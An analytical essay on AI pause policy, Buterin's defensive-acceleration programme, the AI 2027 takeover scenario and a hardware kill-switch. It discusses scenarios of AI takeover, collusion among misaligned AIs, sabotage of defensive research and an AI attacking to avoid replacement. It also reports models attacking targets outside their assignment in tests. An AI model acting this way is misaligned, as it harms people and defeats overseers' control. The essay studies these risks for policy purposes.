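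Suppose, for illustration, that the risk from AI starts at 20 per cent and falls by a quarter each year.

| Year of delay | AI risk at the end of the year | Reduction during the year, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 15% | 5.0 |
| 7th | 2.7% | 0.89 |
| 8th | 2.0% | 0.67 |
| 14th | 0.36% | 0.12 |
| 15th | 0.27% | 0.09 |

For someone who counts only the lives of people now alive, another year of pause stops being worthwhile after seven years, when it would lower the AI risk by less than 0.75 percentage points. Using Bostrom's death rate would shorten those seven years to three. For someone who cares only about whether civilisation survives, another year stops being worthwhile after fourteen. All three periods are longer than the pauses laboratories tried in 2026, which lasted several weeks.

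These pauses would also be hard to enforce. At the slowest rate of algorithmic progress, a seven-year pause fails if any secret project has more than about 0.07 per cent of the leader's computing power. For a fourteen-year pause, the limit is one part in two million. So on these numbers, most people who worry about waiting too long are worrying about pauses that the world is unlikely to manage.

But the example assumes that safety research progresses quickly. If the risk fell by only 2 per cent of its value each year, from 20 per cent to 19.6 in the first, even one year of delay would do existing people more harm than good. For civilisation, waiting would remain worthwhile for about 69 years. Someone who expects alignment to be slow and difficult should therefore want either no pause or an extremely long one, depending on how much they care about future generations. Most of MIRI's disagreement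 with Bostrom comes from how slow and difficult each expects alignment to be and how much weight each gives to future generations.

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, also looked at humanity's survival and was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be rational to take. The model also suggests that selfish actors should accept more risk than humanity should, so whoever controls the launch may want to go ahead too early.

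The background rates may themselves change during a pause. Early AI could make waiting safer by lowering them, for instance through better vaccines, or more dangerous by making biological weapons easier to build. Carlsmith considers the second possibility the biggest reason to doubt that even a perfectly coordinated world would wait for several years. But the comparison assumes that safe superintelligence would remove the background dangers completely and at once. He expects the first years after it arrives to be dangerous too, which makes hurrying less valuable than the simple comparison suggests.

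### Whether a pause would spoil the research it is for

Some opponents of a pause think alignment research would stagnate during one. They point out that before large language models, researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they relied on theory and toy experiments, and several of their favourite ideas turned out to be of little use. Without new models, the field might go back to plausible speculation that nobody can test.

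The comparison is weak, because researchers in a pause that began now would still have the models of 2026. As Amodei argues, these models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, and learning all they can would probably take years. But the objection becomes stronger as a pause goes on, and is strongest against a pause that also takes the best existing models away from researchers. If alignment research is the main purpose of a pause, as Carlsmith thinks, the rules have to give researchers capable models and enough computing power to run them.

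Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse another one when it would do more good.

### The overhang

Hardware and algorithms may keep improving during a pause on training stronger models, and developers could use all of those improvements at once when it ends. This unused progress is called an overhang. If algorithms improved 2.8 times a year and the price of computing fell at its usual rate, a training run after a three-year pause would match one that cost about 50 times as much before it. Bostrom fears that such a leap could be more dangerous than steady progress, since society would have had no chance to get used to the models in between.

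Limits on research and chip production would shrink the overhang but make the regime more intrusive. A regulator could also release the overhang gradually. Four steps, each multiplying effective computing power by about 2.7, would cover the whole factor of 50, with time to test the models after each step.

A gradual release requires the regime to survive the end of the pause. If the agreement collapses, nobody can enforce the steps. Even then, AI would probably be no more capable than if there had been no pause, because without a pause developers would have made the same improvements at least as fast and used them to train models along the way. But the world would have less experience with such models, and much of the time gained could be lost in a few months of very rapid progress.

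## Defensive acceleration and the hope of a stable balance

If a pause collapses into a few months of very rapid progress, the harm will depend partly on how well the world can withstand attacks by then. Vitalik Buterin's d/acc is a programme for strengthening those defences. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) proposed speeding up the technologies that protect people, instead of speeding up or slowing down everything. He had seen too many plans for saving the world that relied on giving a small group extreme power and hoping they would use it wisely, so he also wanted protection that didn't depend on such a group.

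### What counts as defence

Buterin considers a technology to favour offence if it makes it easier to act against other people's interests in ways they feel they must respond to. It favours defence if it makes such acts easier to resist, ideally without help from a large central authority. He divides defence into four fields.

| Field | What it protects | Some of Buterin's examples |
|---|---|---|
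| Physical | Supplies, power and communications | Satellite internet, solar panels with batteries, local manufacturing |
| Biological | People's bodies | Air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet light, early detection, fast vaccines |
| Cyber | Computers, when it is obvious who the attacker is | Secure chips, isolating programs from each other, mathematically verified code |
| Information | People's judgement, when they may disagree about who the attacker is | Community Notes on Twitter, prediction markets, personal AI that warns about scams |

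Buterin classes nuclear weapons as offensive and nuclear power as neutral. An AI that finds flaws in software is harder to classify, because it helps whoever uses it first.

He wants defence to be decentralised partly because he thinks free government depends on it. He argues that Switzerland can leave much of its power to its cantons partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. Where attack is easy, somebody will offer to protect everyone and may then stay in charge permanently. AI surveillance and robot armies would make such a protector even harder to remove.

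The central authority can also cause the disaster. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) gives the example of Covid, which may have come from government-funded research and which the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge as airborne. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discusses a related idea, "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that provide safety without taking away people's freedom.

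### The argument over AI 2027

Buterin makes his most detailed case that defence could work against a superintelligence in his reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its worse ending, an AI called Consensus-1 takes control of the economy and in mid-2030 releases a dozen biological weapons. The weapons spread quietly until almost everyone is infected. A chemical spray then triggers them, and most people die within hours.

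In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objects that the attacker's powers grow enormously in that scenario while everyone else's defences stay about the same, even though the scenario also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn the world's fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install some sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings.

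He thinks a high chance that an attack would at least partly fail could deter an AI that already has a powerful position, though he doesn't claim that people would win such a war. Suppose an AI already has 60 per cent of what it wants and would lose everything if its attack failed. It should attack only if it thinks its chance of success is above 60 per cent. But if it expects its developers to replace it soon, and so expects to get only 5 per cent of what it wants without attacking, a 10 per cent chance of success is enough. Deterrence therefore works better on an AI that is doing well than on a misaligned AI that is about to be caught.

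Buterin names three preconditions for his defences to work on a large scale. Local authorities outside Consensus-1's control must run physical security. The AI must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once, and it must not control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, doubts these conditions would hold. He expects the leading companies to merge with their rivals or drive them out of business, so there may be no independent second-strongest AI. If there is one, it may be misaligned too, since its developer was also racing. Even an aligned rival six months behind would probably lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier, but he expects the extra work of aligning an AI would alone set a company back by more than three months.

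How far ahead a six-month lead puts a developer depends on how fast AI improves. If capability, on some measure, doubles every six months, the leader is twice as capable as a rival six months behind. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. Buterin's argument is therefore strongest if AI improves gradually, and he says it becomes more compelling with longer timelines. In the discussion under the post, Tom Davidson thought a six-month lag would be fine anyway, because building physical infrastructure and taking over the world would both take years.

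Kokotajlo's other main worry is sabotage. People would rely on the leading AI for much of their defensive research, and it could visibly fund many defensive projects while neglecting the ones that would stop it. Davidson suggested asking human experts separately for their 50 best ideas and being suspicious if the AI had missed a great one. Kokotajlo replied that people inside the company would disagree about whether an omission showed bad intent or just different judgement. Davidson's test takes little effort and is worth doing, but it can catch only the omissions that human experts would notice.

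Kokotajlo and Buterin agree on more than this suggests. Kokotajlo accepts that real events would be messier than his scenario and that building a single dominant AI shouldn't be the only plan. He also shares Buterin's concern about treating open-source AI as simply bad. He challenged Buterin to write an alternative scenario showing who builds the defences and when. That would be a good test of the idea, because the timing is the hardest part to get right.

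### What a defensive equilibrium requires

A defensive equilibrium asks for more than defences that would have stopped Consensus-1 in 2030. It requires defence to

- stay ahead as AI improves on both sides;
- cover the weakest targets whose failure could lead to a catastrophe;
- work against an AI that makes its own plans, as well as against people who use AI as a tool.

AI makes the first two conditions harder to meet because it makes attempts cheap. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one breach is

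1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If attackers make 1,000 attempts and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one breach is 63 per cent. If better defences halve the success rate but the number of attempts rises tenfold, the chance is over 99 per cent. Defenders would have to cut the success rate tenfold to keep the chance at 63 per cent, and to about one in a million to bring it down to 1 per cent.

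This matters most where a single breach can cause a catastrophe, as with a sufficiently dangerous pathogen. Most computer break-ins don't have such severe effects. If attackers shut down a town's water system but engineers can run the pumps by hand, the attack succeeds without killing many people. So defenders can also make progress by limiting the damage from successful attacks, which is the purpose of much of Buterin's physical defence.

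The balance can also shift as both sides spend more. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models ground invasions and cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered flaws in software. In both cases, growing investment helps the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high.

A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, and an attacker and a defender each independently find any given flaw with probability p. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use a flaw only if the attacker alone finds it, which has probability p(1 − p).

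| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker has at least one it can use |
|---|---|
| 1% | 63% |
| 50% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 10% |
| 99.99% | 1% |

More searching makes things worse for the defender until each side finds half the flaws. After that it helps, but finding 99 per cent of them only brings the defender back to where it began. So defence can win in the end even if the next several years are bad for defenders.

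The example makes some assumptions that help defenders and some that hurt them. If both sides use the same AI, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender, who can repair them. But if the attacker's AI is more capable, there may be flaws that the defender would never find however long it searched, and the attacker needs only one. Garfinkel and Dafoe's result is therefore some reason for hope if both sides have large amounts of AI labour, but much less if a superintelligence faces something weaker.

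### Cyber defence

Buterin thinks cybersecurity will eventually strongly favour defence. If AI that finds bugs is available to everyone, developers can run it on their own code before releasing it. He expects some bugs to remain because people's intentions are complicated, and others because companies will prefer adding features to perfecting unimportant programs. He doesn't think either reason applies to bugs that would let an attacker take control of "the thing keeping us alive".

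As evidence, he cites a trend of falling bug rates in code written with the best security techniques, but an AI research tool compiled the data, so they deserve little weight. His observation about cryptocurrency is better evidence. Anyone who could break into the right wallets could anonymously steal hundreds of billions of dollars, yet as of 2023 most of that money had gone unstolen for over a decade. This shows that careful defence can withstand highly motivated human attackers. But hospitals and water companies are rarely as careful as the people who hold that money, and AI attackers may be better than human ones.

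He also argues that if 100 million superintelligent copies couldn't write code without such flaws, superintelligence must be much weaker than people fear. This is a clever reply to anyone who says perfect security is impossible, but it doesn't help if the copies are working for the attacker.

Tests in 2026 suggest that AI models are quickly getting better at cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, tested an unreleased version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The model completed a simulated supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they trust, in 29.2 per cent of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. Nobody had asked it to do this, and the targets were outside its assignment. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3 per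 cent of runs.

If runs were independent, ten runs at those rates would include at least one such attack 97 per cent of the time with Astra and 48 per cent with Sol. The runs were simulated, so the figures don't measure the success rate against real companies. But the attacks are directly relevant to the third condition, because the model chose the targets itself. They are also a problem for a defence that relies on patching, since people get patches from their suppliers too.

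Laboratories have responded by restricting access. In September OpenAI classed Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level of cyber capability in its safety framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full cyber abilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

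The middle rows of the table support this policy. As long as more searching still helps attackers, giving the best tools to trusted defenders first is safer than giving them to everyone. But this works only if defenders can repair the flaws they find before attackers get a comparable model, and patching was already the bottleneck in Project Glasswing.

Restricted access also conflicts with d/acc. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program, or the government of a small country, may not be on OpenAI's list. A company that decides who gets the best protection also has the kind of power Buterin distrusts. He would want wide access to such tools, though he does not go nearly as far as saying that accelerating frontier AI is good if it is open source. A compromise would be to give the weakest targets early help, including people to install the repairs, whether or not those targets could use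 the model themselves.

Buterin suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe, so that everyone who owns a data centre or a laboratory has a reason to secure it. A rural hospital that can't afford security would still need somebody else to pay for it.

### Biological defence

Biology is the field where Buterin gives the most concrete numbers. He estimates that cleaner air could reduce the transmission of airborne disease fourfold, that telling infected people at once could reduce it threefold, and that strengthening the immune system of the airways could reduce it by a factor of 1.5. Together that is

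4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

He says a reduction of 10 to 20 times would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles. A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others when nobody is immune, so stopping it could take a reduction of about 18 times, and 10 times would be too little.

If clean air reaches only the places where 80 per cent of transmission happens, it cuts transmission by a factor of 2.5 instead of four, and the three measures together cut it by a factor of about 11. That would still easily stop a disease like the original strain of Covid, in which each person infected about three others, but not an engineered one that spread like measles. These are Buterin's own rough estimates, and nobody has tried the three measures together on a whole population.

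Still, clean air does better than most defences as attackers become more capable. A filter removes a particle whatever genome it carries, so a cleverer designer can't easily evade it by changing the pathogen. Detection has a similar strength if it doesn't depend on knowing what to look for. Buterin points out that ordinary PCR tests find only known sequences, whereas broader sequencing of air or wastewater can reveal new ones. If infections double every three days, detecting an outbreak ten days earlier means facing about a tenth as many cases.

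Vaccines are slower because somebody has to design them after the pathogen appears. Buterin hopes that within a month of an outbreak, people will be able to make a vaccine locally and take it as a nasal spray. Balvi, a funding organisation set up after a cryptocurrency windfall in 2021, supports open-source vaccine projects such as RaDVaC and PopVax, as well as research on ultraviolet light and cheap tests. In January 2025 Buterin reported progress on vaccines and "growing recognition of the value of healthy indoor air", but most of the world's schools and offices are still a long way from having filters.

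An attacker that makes its own plans could avoid all of these defenses by choosing a weapon that isn't airborne. Buterin acknowledges that his measures don't cover mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules) or mosquito-sized killer drones, though he thinks neither would bring a sudden, complete victory. A reader of Kokotajlo's post expected a superintelligence to combine several attacks, perhaps including poisoned water, and to spend years beforehand making preparation seem foolish.

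In the same discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky raised the question of whether people would have the will to build defences. If defensive AI naturally keeps up with harmful AI, he asked, where is the AI that can talk people out of psychosis brought on by chatbots? He added that even Covid led neither to a ban on risky virus research nor to huge investment in defence. His examples are good evidence that defence won't appear automatically, though they don't show that it is impossible. Buterin also thinks it takes deliberate effort, since he cites solar power and the recovery of the ozone layer as improvements that happened because people made them happen.

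### Physical and information defence

Physical defence is good at keeping people alive through a disruption. Buterin notes that most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains, so a town that can produce its own power and food is much safer. But Kokotajlo points out that a country can survive an attack and still lose the war. France could have a power grid that no superintelligence can hack and still be defeated by an army of robots built by the American and Chinese economies. Switzerland's mountains helped it against soldiers who had to climb them, but they might not help against an army like that.

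For information, Buterin would give everybody an AI that runs on their own device and is loyal to them. A person facing a superintelligent persuader would then have a slightly less capable analyst on their side. He thinks it would be very hard to get everybody using one quickly, so he would start with politicians, officials and the staff of important companies, many of whom already consult several AIs.

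This defence depends on alignment. If nobody knows how to make an AI loyal to its owner, as in Kokotajlo's scenario, the analyst is no more trustworthy than the persuader. Simple tools that check web addresses or flag scams don't have this problem, but they wouldn't protect a president from a persuasive, trusted adviser.

### Whether cautious actors could outnumber reckless ones

A related hope is that careful companies and governments with their own AI will be numerous and strong enough to restrain reckless ones. Buterin would rather "armor the sheep" than hunt down all the wolves, because hunting requires surveillance, which a powerful AI could use for its own purposes. Kokotajlo would decide case by case. He notes that societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because they can't give everyone body armour. He thinks it could be safe for some weaker AIs to be misaligned as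 long as the most powerful ones weren't.

How large a majority the cautious need depends on the balance between attack and defence. Suppose defenders have to spend k times as much as an attacker to stop it. Then the cautious side needs more than

k / (1 + k)

of the total resources. If k is nine, it needs more than 90 per cent, and if k is 99, more than 99 per cent. Better protection lowers k, so armouring the sheep also means that fewer shepherds are needed.

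Cautious developers also have to keep their majority of the resources. Reckless developers may grow faster because they skip safety work. If they start with 10 per cent of the resources and double them three times a year, while the cautious developers double theirs twice a year, the two sides are equal after a little over three years. A durable pause or an enforced speed limit would prevent this, but stability would then depend largely on restraint.

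Having many separate AIs might not help if they all fail in the same way. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, commented that even hundreds of leading companies would train their systems with similar methods and data. Lukas Finnveden thought that if the systems all turned out misaligned, they would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide what they took.

Davidson was less sure, since a single AI that informed on the others could ruin the plot, and people can offer it a reward that courts would enforce. Finnveden liked the idea of such offers but thought it less than 50 per cent likely that people would offer enough, even if doing so would save them. The outcome would depend heavily on whether laboratories had made believable offers beforehand, which they could start doing now.

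### How long defences would have to hold

Demski's main objection to Buterin is that a misaligned superintelligence would probably find a better way to kill people than any people can think of, so showing that one plan after another would fail proves little. The objection holds for defences designed against particular attacks. It is weaker against defences that rest on physics or mathematical proof, such as air filters and verified code, but these protect only some of what people need. No one has shown that a society could protect everything this way, so a permanent defensive equilibrium with hostile superintelligences looks unlikely.

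Defences could still be valuable if they only had to hold until researchers solved alignment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that good defences reduce the chance of a catastrophe to 0.5 per cent in the first year, but that the chance doubles each year as attackers improve. The world would then have a 97 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe until alignment was solved if that took three years, 85 per cent if it took five, and only 18 per cent if it took eight.

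Buterin takes the opposite view. He describes legal liability and his proposed soft pause as stopgaps, because what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. He wants to use the time they gain to build defences, which he regards as the more stable part of the plan. Either view can be right, depending on the protection. A pause gives builders time to put filters into schools, and the filters will still work after it ends, whereas a program that spots today's cyberattacks will need constant replacement.

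Buterin doesn't think defence answers every question about the future either. He thinks a world where people simply give orders to a superintelligence would be unstable, and that people in a world run by friendly superintelligences would end up as something like pets. In the long term, he hopes to connect human brains and computers more and more closely until superintelligence is a combination of the two. The defences would have to last until then, and he thinks superintelligence could arrive anywhere from five to fifty years from now.

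## The hardware pause as a fallback in defensive-acceleration writing

Critics of Buterin's 2023 essay in AI safety argued that people would have time to build his defences if superintelligence were fifty years away, but might not if it were five. They thought human-level AI might be three years off and superintelligence another three, so people would also have to slow down the dangerous work. Buterin found this the most compelling argument against the essay. In January 2025 he responded by describing the regulation he would support if the risk were high and time were short. He would start with legal liability. If that was too weak, he would want the ability to switch off most of the world's AI hardware for a year or two.

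The proposal is surprising because he wants protection that doesn't depend on a central authority, and he worries about regulation in general. He thinks most rules fit only the technology of the day. For example, California's SB-1047 bill covered models that cost over $100 million to train, but the Chinese company DeepSeek then trained a leading model for about $6 million. Governments also tend to exempt their own armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of a disaster with superintelligence. He designed the hardware pause largely to avoid these two problems.

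### Liability first

Under a liability regime, people could sue whoever was responsible for the harm an AI did. Buterin would hold users liable first, because they decide exactly what an AI is used for. If they had to pay for its mistakes, they would prefer AI that keeps responding to their intentions over agents that act on their own. Some users are anonymous or too poor to pay, but he points out that a developer's average customer is neither, so developers would still want to sell products that keep their customers from being sued.

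He would also hold deployers (companies that offer AI as a service) and developers liable, since they have money and a lot of influence over how safe a model is. Because a developer that publishes its model can't control what other people do with it, he would let people build things they don't control, but require those who keep control to use some of it for the public's purposes. He would extend liability to the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks.

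Liability doesn't require lawmakers to predict which technology will be dangerous. But as Buterin admits, it doesn't reach armies and others who are above the law. It also becomes weaker as the possible harm grows, because a company can't lose more than it has, and nobody can sue after human extinction. If a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1 per cent risk of doing $100 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company's own expected loss is only $10 billion, so its incentive to avoid the damage is a hundredth of what it should be.

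### How the switch would work

The simpler version of the pause relies on existing proposals to register AI hardware and verify its location, so that governments know what to shut down. Buterin's more advanced version would build the shutdown into the hardware:

1. Manufacturers put a trusted chip into industrial-scale AI hardware, but not into consumer devices.
2. Once a week, three major international bodies each issue a digital signature, a code that only they can produce and any device can check. At least one of the three has no military ties.
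3. The trusted chip lets the hardware run for another week only if it receives all three signatures.
4. To start a pause, a body withholds its signature.

The same signatures authorise every device, so the signers can't keep an army's chips running while they stop everyone else's. Buterin fears that if governments relied on legal shutdown orders instead, they would gradually add exemptions for the military. Random inspections would check that the trusted chips were in place.

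This all-or-nothing design largely explains why Buterin can accept a global switch. The signers would have enormous power, but they could use it in only one way and couldn't favour their friends. If limits are necessary, he would rather they apply to everyone equally, and he contrasts this design with export controls, which assume that one side is trustworthy, and with Aschenbrenner's proposal that America should win the race and then limit how much hardware China may run.

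He would accept a cut of 90 to 99 per cent because the last few per cent would be the most oppressive to enforce. A complete shutdown would need kill switches in laptops and harsh measures against small countries. He also expects the nuisance of getting a signature online every week to discourage anyone from extending the scheme to consumer devices.

Requiring all three signatures lets any one body start a pause by not signing, but it also means that one missed signature can cause a shutdown by accident. If each body accidentally failed to sign in one week out of a thousand, independently of the others, the chance of an accidental worldwide shutdown in any given year would be about 14 per cent. Requiring only two of the three signatures would reduce this to about 0.02 per cent, but no body could then start a pause by itself. A grace period of a few days would also prevent most accidents,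 but it would delay a deliberate pause.

Even without a grace period, a pause could take up to a week to start, with an average delay of three and a half days. That delay matters a great deal if an AI is already attacking, but hardly at all if the danger is a model somebody plans to train next year.

### What the time is for

Buterin wants the pause to give humanity time to prepare, and he thinks one year of "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. He also thinks the pause could help people who were already fighting a runaway superintelligence, because cutting its available computing power by a factor of 10 to 100 could decide who won.

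He doesn't expect restraint to last for ever, because whoever finds a deniable way to cheat gets ahead. Better algorithms would also cancel out a 90 per cent cut in about one or two years, at the slower estimated rates of progress. A 99 per cent cut would last twice as long.

A more serious obstacle to using the time well is that the switch would also turn off the AI systems that were finding software flaws, designing vaccines or doing alignment research. If safety and defence used 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power, then after a 95 per cent cut they would need everything that was left to carry on as before, and much of it would be scattered across consumer devices and unregistered machines. The pause would therefore give people time but take away most of their early trustworthy AI. That may be acceptable for fitting air filters, which mainly takes electricians and money, but it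 would be very bad for automated alignment research. The signers could not exempt that research without giving up the all-or-nothing design.

### What Buterin said about data centres

In December 2025 US senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on new AI data centres. According to Basu's *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*, Buterin replied on X on 17 December that it would be better to build a pause button that could cut computing power by 90 to 99 per cent if the risks became more acute. Buterin also wanted policymakers to treat very large data centres differently from small or decentralised ones.

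By 8 November 2026 Buterin was more in favour of slowing down straight away. Five days earlier, voters in ten states had decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and Sanders had again called for a national moratorium. Frances (2026), in *Crypto Bubble Check*, quotes Buterin as writing that "a slowdown in compute hyper-scaling seems quite net good". He gave three reasons. He argued that better algorithms will let today's data centres do in four years, and probably sooner, what bigger ones could do in two. He also thought the world needs the extra time to protect itself against cyberattacks and biological risks. His third reason was that science depends on much besides AI, so slowing AI by a year would slow science by much less.

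His first reason applies to the dangers of AI as well as the benefits, since a moratorium that delays the benefits by two years at most delays the dangers by no more than that. But he can consistently support both measures, because a moratorium limits how fast computing power grows, while the button removes computing power that already exists.

The two measures can even conflict. Suppose manufacturers put the trusted chip into all new hardware from a certain date, and nobody modifies or retires the old hardware. If the world's AI computing power triples every year, 90 per cent of it will be switchable after about two years and 99 per cent after about four. If a moratorium slows growth to 50 per cent a year, it will take nearly six years to reach 90 per cent and more than eleven to reach 99 per cent. A government that wanted both measures would have to make owners modify or scrap their existing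 chips.

In December 2026 Buterin argued against another way of bringing about a worldwide halt. Scott Alexander had criticised people who urge laboratories and their staff to stop unilaterally and raise awareness. According to Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander thinks a global pause is the best plan but probably won't happen, so he also wants to protect the chances of safety-minded companies. Buterin objected to a version of this in which a supposedly safe company gains a decisive lead, halts its rivals everywhere, solves alignment in private and then shares out the gains. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports his argument that if several laboratories tried this, each would see the others as a threat.

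Buterin preferred to spread defensive tools widely and to physically divide a model's weights between countries, so that no single organisation controlled all of them. Like the three signatures, dividing the weights would prevent anyone from running the most powerful AI without other people's consent. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports that he also wants cross-border oversight and publicly available models. But public models would make a pause harder to enforce, because anyone with unlocked hardware could keep running and improving them.

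### Who would press the button, and on what evidence

Buterin would use the switch if there were warning signs that nearly superintelligent AI was starting to do things that risked catastrophic damage. He has also suggested agreeing in advance on triggers for a temporary slowdown, with development continuing as usual until one occurs. The examples in Srugim's *הקריאה למאסק וצוקרברג* are a global pandemic, a sharp rise in unemployment caused by automation, and signs that people are losing control of the technology.

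Agreeing on triggers beforehand is sensible, because companies will find reasons to continue once a lot of money depends on continuing. But a pandemic is a poor trigger for a hardware pause, because it might have nothing to do with AI and turning off the hardware could interrupt the search for a vaccine. Signs of losing control of AI are much more relevant but also much vaguer. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on their own initiative, some people would have called the attack a sign of losing control and others a badly isolated test.

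Freese (2026) argues in *The Pause Button Nobody Owns* that a pause button is mainly a matter of political authority, and that somebody outside the race has to hold it. Buterin's three bodies would meet this condition if they were really independent, but he doesn't name them. International bodies usually depend on governments for their money and staff, and the most powerful governments have AI companies of their own.

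The scheme protects poorly against people who want to cause a pause, because they would need to control only one of the three bodies, whereas preventing a pause would require control of all three. A government that controlled one body could threaten to stop the world's AI unless it got what it wanted. Carrying out the threat would stop its own AI too, so the threat would be most believable from a country with little AI to lose. One body could also extend a pause well beyond two years, because the hardware cannot restart without its signature.

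*AI 2040*'s Plan A includes a similar switch, but different parties would control it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, either the United States or China could eventually halt the chips in registered data centres at any time. Alexander answers the charge of surveillance by comparing the rules with those for addictive medicines such as Xanax, whose manufacturers and pharmacies must register and accept inspections. He expects chips to become perhaps a few per cent more expensive. The comparison makes registration look ordinary, but drug regulators have no equivalent power to disable the product itself.

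### Tampering, stockpiles and force

A trusted chip has to resist tampering by its owner. A state could take the hardware apart in private for months, and it would need to defeat the lock only once to learn how to do it again. Inspections would catch some of this, but only at sites inspectors knew about. The signatures may also become less secure over time. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reports that American security agencies and several large technology companies have called for a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Hardware used for many years would need a way to update its lock, and attackers would try to exploit the updates.

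The pause could also give an advantage to anyone who had stockpiled chips. If a government had hidden 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power and the switch turned off 95 per cent, that government would have 60 per cent of what remained. A scheme meant to treat everyone equally would have given the least honest participant a dominant position for a year or two. The last few per cent would matter much less if they were spread over millions of laptops.

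One of Buterin's readers called the proposal naive because it would need military enforcement, which the reader was sure would never happen. Coinlive reports that Buterin agreed the task would be daunting, but replied that almost every proposal for dealing with very powerful AI is difficult in some way. His reply is true but doesn't address the objection about military enforcement.

The design provides at least part of a better answer. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so governments could do most of the enforcing at the factories, years before a crisis, and nobody would have to bomb a data centre on the day of the pause. This works only if the countries that control those factories agree. The objection still holds for a country that builds its own chips without locks or removes the locks from imported ones. Sanctions might change its mind, but Buterin's scheme has no equivalent of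 the military strikes that MIRI's draft treaty allows as a last resort.

### How it differs from MIRI's Off Switch

Both proposals would put the means to stop in place before anyone has decided to use it. They differ in what they would stop and for how long.

| | Buterin's soft pause | MIRI's Off Switch |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Warning signs of catastrophic damage from very advanced AI | A decision by governments, possibly before any such damage |
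| Duration | One to two years | Several levels, up to a halt of decades or longer |
| What stops | Nearly all industrial AI hardware, whatever it is doing | Dangerous AI projects, with harmless uses continuing |
| Main purpose | Time to prepare and strengthen defences | Time to learn how to build superintelligence safely |

MIRI's version is better suited to a long halt, because hospitals could keep using AI for diagnosis. But it requires officials to judge which projects are dangerous, which lets armies and favoured companies argue for exemptions. Buterin's version avoids that judgement by stopping everything, which people would probably tolerate only briefly.

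The soft pause could be one setting of the Off Switch, used in the first weeks of an emergency while inspectors worked out what could safely restart. MIRI would then want a selective halt that lasted until researchers had solved alignment, while Buterin would want to turn everything back on once the defences were ready.

### Whether the fallback is a concession

On its face, the proposal looks like an admission that defence isn't enough. Buterin promised safety without a central authority, then asked for three international bodies that could together switch off the world's AI. Nobody would need those bodies if defence reliably stayed ahead of attack.

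But one can also read the pause as a way to fix a timing problem. Suppose the defences need eight years of work at the normal pace and dangerous AI is five years away. A two-year pause gives the builders seven years, one too few. If the emergency makes them work twice as fast during the pause, they get nine years' worth of work done and finish in time. On this reading, Buterin concedes that defences may arrive too late but still believes they would hold once built. That fits his description of the pause as a stopgap and explains why he asks for only a year or two.

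This reading depends on the defences continuing to work against the more capable AI that people build after the pause. If the defences fell behind again, a second pause would be harder to impose, because anyone who had lost a year of business to the first would have a good reason to buy hardware without the lock.

The reading also doesn't cover the other use Buterin gives for the switch, which is to weaken a runaway superintelligence in the middle of a fight. In that case the pause is itself the defence rather than a way to gain time to build defences, and it depends on the kind of central authority that d/acc tries to do without.
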